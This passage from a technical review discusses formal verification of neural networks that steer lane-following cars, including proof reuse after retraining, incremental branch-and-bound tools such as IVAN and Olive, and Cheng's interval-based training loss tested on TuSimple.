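Cheng and Yan tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane on a race track. The car's network takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and returns one number between 0 and 1. Multiplying this number by 224 gives the horizontal position of the next waypoint in the image, and the vertical position is always 75. They first trained the network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects, then replaced the last layer and continued training on hand-labelled images from the track.

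The team verified the layers after the convolutions. The region for the proof ran from each neuron's smallest recorded value to its largest, plus a buffer. The car then drove around the track with a monitor, and whenever an image produced values outside the region, the team recorded the wider limits for a second verification. They also retrained the network four times, each time starting from the previous version. ReluVal, a tool based on symbolic intervals, computed the layer bounds. For the new checks, the team split the verified part of the network into two pieces.

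The table gives the time for each new check as a share of the original verification time.

| Change | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged region | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Changed weights | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

If the original proof took an hour, 0.16% would be about six seconds and 37.52% about 23 minutes. Cheng and Yan say the 37.52% is higher because the first network was already quick to verify, which left less time to save.

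The times for changed weights cover only the slower of the two pieces, as if both ran in parallel. On a single machine, checking both could take up to twice as long, or about 75% of the original time in the first case. For an enlarged region, checking the first piece was enough.

The team froze the convolution weights during retraining so that all the versions would share the same region. The savings therefore apply to updates of the head, and the study did not measure the work needed after a change to the encoder. The properties also held in every case, so the results don't show how long an engineer would need to redo part of the proof after a failed check. The paper gives no absolute times, layer sizes or limits for a safe waypoint, so it is hard to predict the savings for another network. Still, this is the only published test of proof reuse on a network that steers from camera images,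 and even on the pessimistic reading of the first case, reusing the proof was faster than starting over.

### Reusing the solver's search

A branch-and-bound solver produces a tree of cases, in which each branch fixes a ReLU as active or inactive. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) store this tree and reuse it to verify a new version of the network with the same architecture. Their tool, IVAN, starts from the cases at the ends of the old branches, since the solver probably couldn't have settled the problem with fewer. It also removes splits that contributed little. In their illustrative example, a solver that starts from scratch computes bounds nine times, while IVAN computes them three times. IVAN calculates every remaining case with the new weights, so an unsuitable tree can slow verification but can't cause IVAN to accept a false property.

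IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved on IVAN with Olive, which first examines the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. On one digit classifier with 12% of its weights removed, Olive was about 35 times as fast as ordinary branch and bound, while IVAN was 2.3 times as fast. When the property held, however, Olive took about as long as IVAN, because a proof has to cover every case regardless of order. Olive is therefore most useful for quickly finding out that an update has broken the property.

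Both tools also did better than α,β-CROWN run from scratch in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. The team chose properties whose old proofs had many cases, which favours reuse. They altered the networks by removing weights or storing them as 8-bit integers, and did not retrain them on new data. The results are therefore most relevant to an engineer who has verified a head and then needs a second proof for the quantized version in the car.

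Solvers also derive facts during one search that they could reuse in another, but not all of these remain true. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that the solver has ruled out. A conflict remains valid if the network is the same and the new search is narrower. In a larger region, or with new weights, a combination that was impossible may become possible, and a solver that kept the conflict could miss a counterexample. Cheng and Yan note the same problem with cuts, the extra constraints that MILP solvers derive to exclude fractional solutions.

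Conflicts can therefore help when an engineer tightens the region after a false alarm and runs the solver again, but not when new road data enlarge the region. Elsaleh and colleagues added conflicts to Marabou and tested them on problems that the solver repeatedly divides into smaller regions. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

### Training a head that is easier to prove

If an update requires retraining anyway, the engineer can use the retraining to obtain a head with tighter bounds. Cheng changes the loss, the number that training minimizes, so that it doesn't penalize outputs within a tolerance Δ of the label and accounts for changes of up to κ in every feature at a chosen layer.

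For each training image, the method computes the feature vector at that layer and widens each value to an interval from κ below to κ above. Interval arithmetic then gives a lower limit L and an upper limit U for the output. The loss for that output is the average distance by which L and U lie outside the tolerance:

loss = ½ (distance of L from the allowed interval + distance of U from it).

Suppose the label is 1.5 and Δ is 2.5, so outputs from −1 to 4 are acceptable. If the disturbed output ranges from L = −2 to U = 5.5, L is 1 too low and U is 1.5 too high, which gives a loss of 1.25. If the whole range lay between −1 and 4, the loss would be zero. Training squares the loss for each image and averages the results over all images. When Δ and κ are both zero, the method reduces to ordinary mean squared error, so Cheng suggests starting there, then introducing the tolerance and finally increasing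 κ.

A loss of exactly zero guarantees that if a new image's feature vector differs from some training image's by at most κ in every feature, the network's output is within Δ of that training image's label. In the image of the 500-metre-radius bend discussed earlier, the correct waypoint is at y = −0.4. With a tolerance Δ of 0.5 metres, every feature vector within κ of that image's would lead to a waypoint no further left than 0.1 metres, which rules out "far left". Ruling out "straight ahead" (−0.2 to 0.2) would require a tolerance below 0.2 metres.

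The guarantee requires no characterizer, but it covers only small boxes around the training vectors. A data region includes the space between those boxes, so proving the steering property still requires the solver. Cheng also observes that in practice the loss never approaches zero. But the argument works for each image separately, so an engineer can count the training images with zero loss and claim the guarantee around those.

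Starting at a late layer keeps the intervals from growing through the whole network, and the number of earlier convolution layers doesn't affect the time to compute them. The loss penalizes weights that make the output range wide, which should also leave fewer undecided ReLUs for the solver. Cheng doesn't measure solving times, so it is unknown how much easier the later proof becomes. If this training also changes the encoder, the engineer should finish it before building the data region.

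Cheng tried the method on TuSimple, a public dataset of motorway images with labelled lane markings. The network had to find the horizontal centre of the car's own lane at a fixed height in the image. Cheng cropped away most of the sky and reduced the images to 320 × 128 pixels in greyscale. He trained twenty networks, differing only in their random starting weights, for 30 epochs (passes through the data). He then trained the best six for another 10 epochs with the new loss, using Δ = 10 and κ = 0.01 at a fully connected layer close to the output.

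To compare the networks before and after the extra training, Cheng disturbed the images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever increases the error. He measured how large the change had to be to move an originally perfect prediction by 80 pixels, or about 6% of the original image width. In two of the six networks, many images needed a larger change after the new training, while in another the training made little difference. Average accuracy stayed about the same.

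This is weak evidence, partly because the networks with the new loss had trained for 10 epochs longer than the ones Cheng compared them with, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. The test also used one simple attack on the pixels, whereas the guarantee concerns the features. Cheng calls for tests on more datasets and with other choices of Δ, κ and layer.

Training with interval bounds has since become standard for image classifiers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training, which aims to make robustness provable. The experiments in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) use an open-source library, CTRAIN. However, classifier training bounds the differences between class scores, so a waypoint network would still need a tolerance like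 Cheng's.

Certified training may also make later updates easier. Das and colleagues found that stored bounds generally fitted more often in networks with certified training than in ordinary ones. But they compared queries on an unchanged network, and nobody has yet tested whether the advantage remains after a steering head is retrained.
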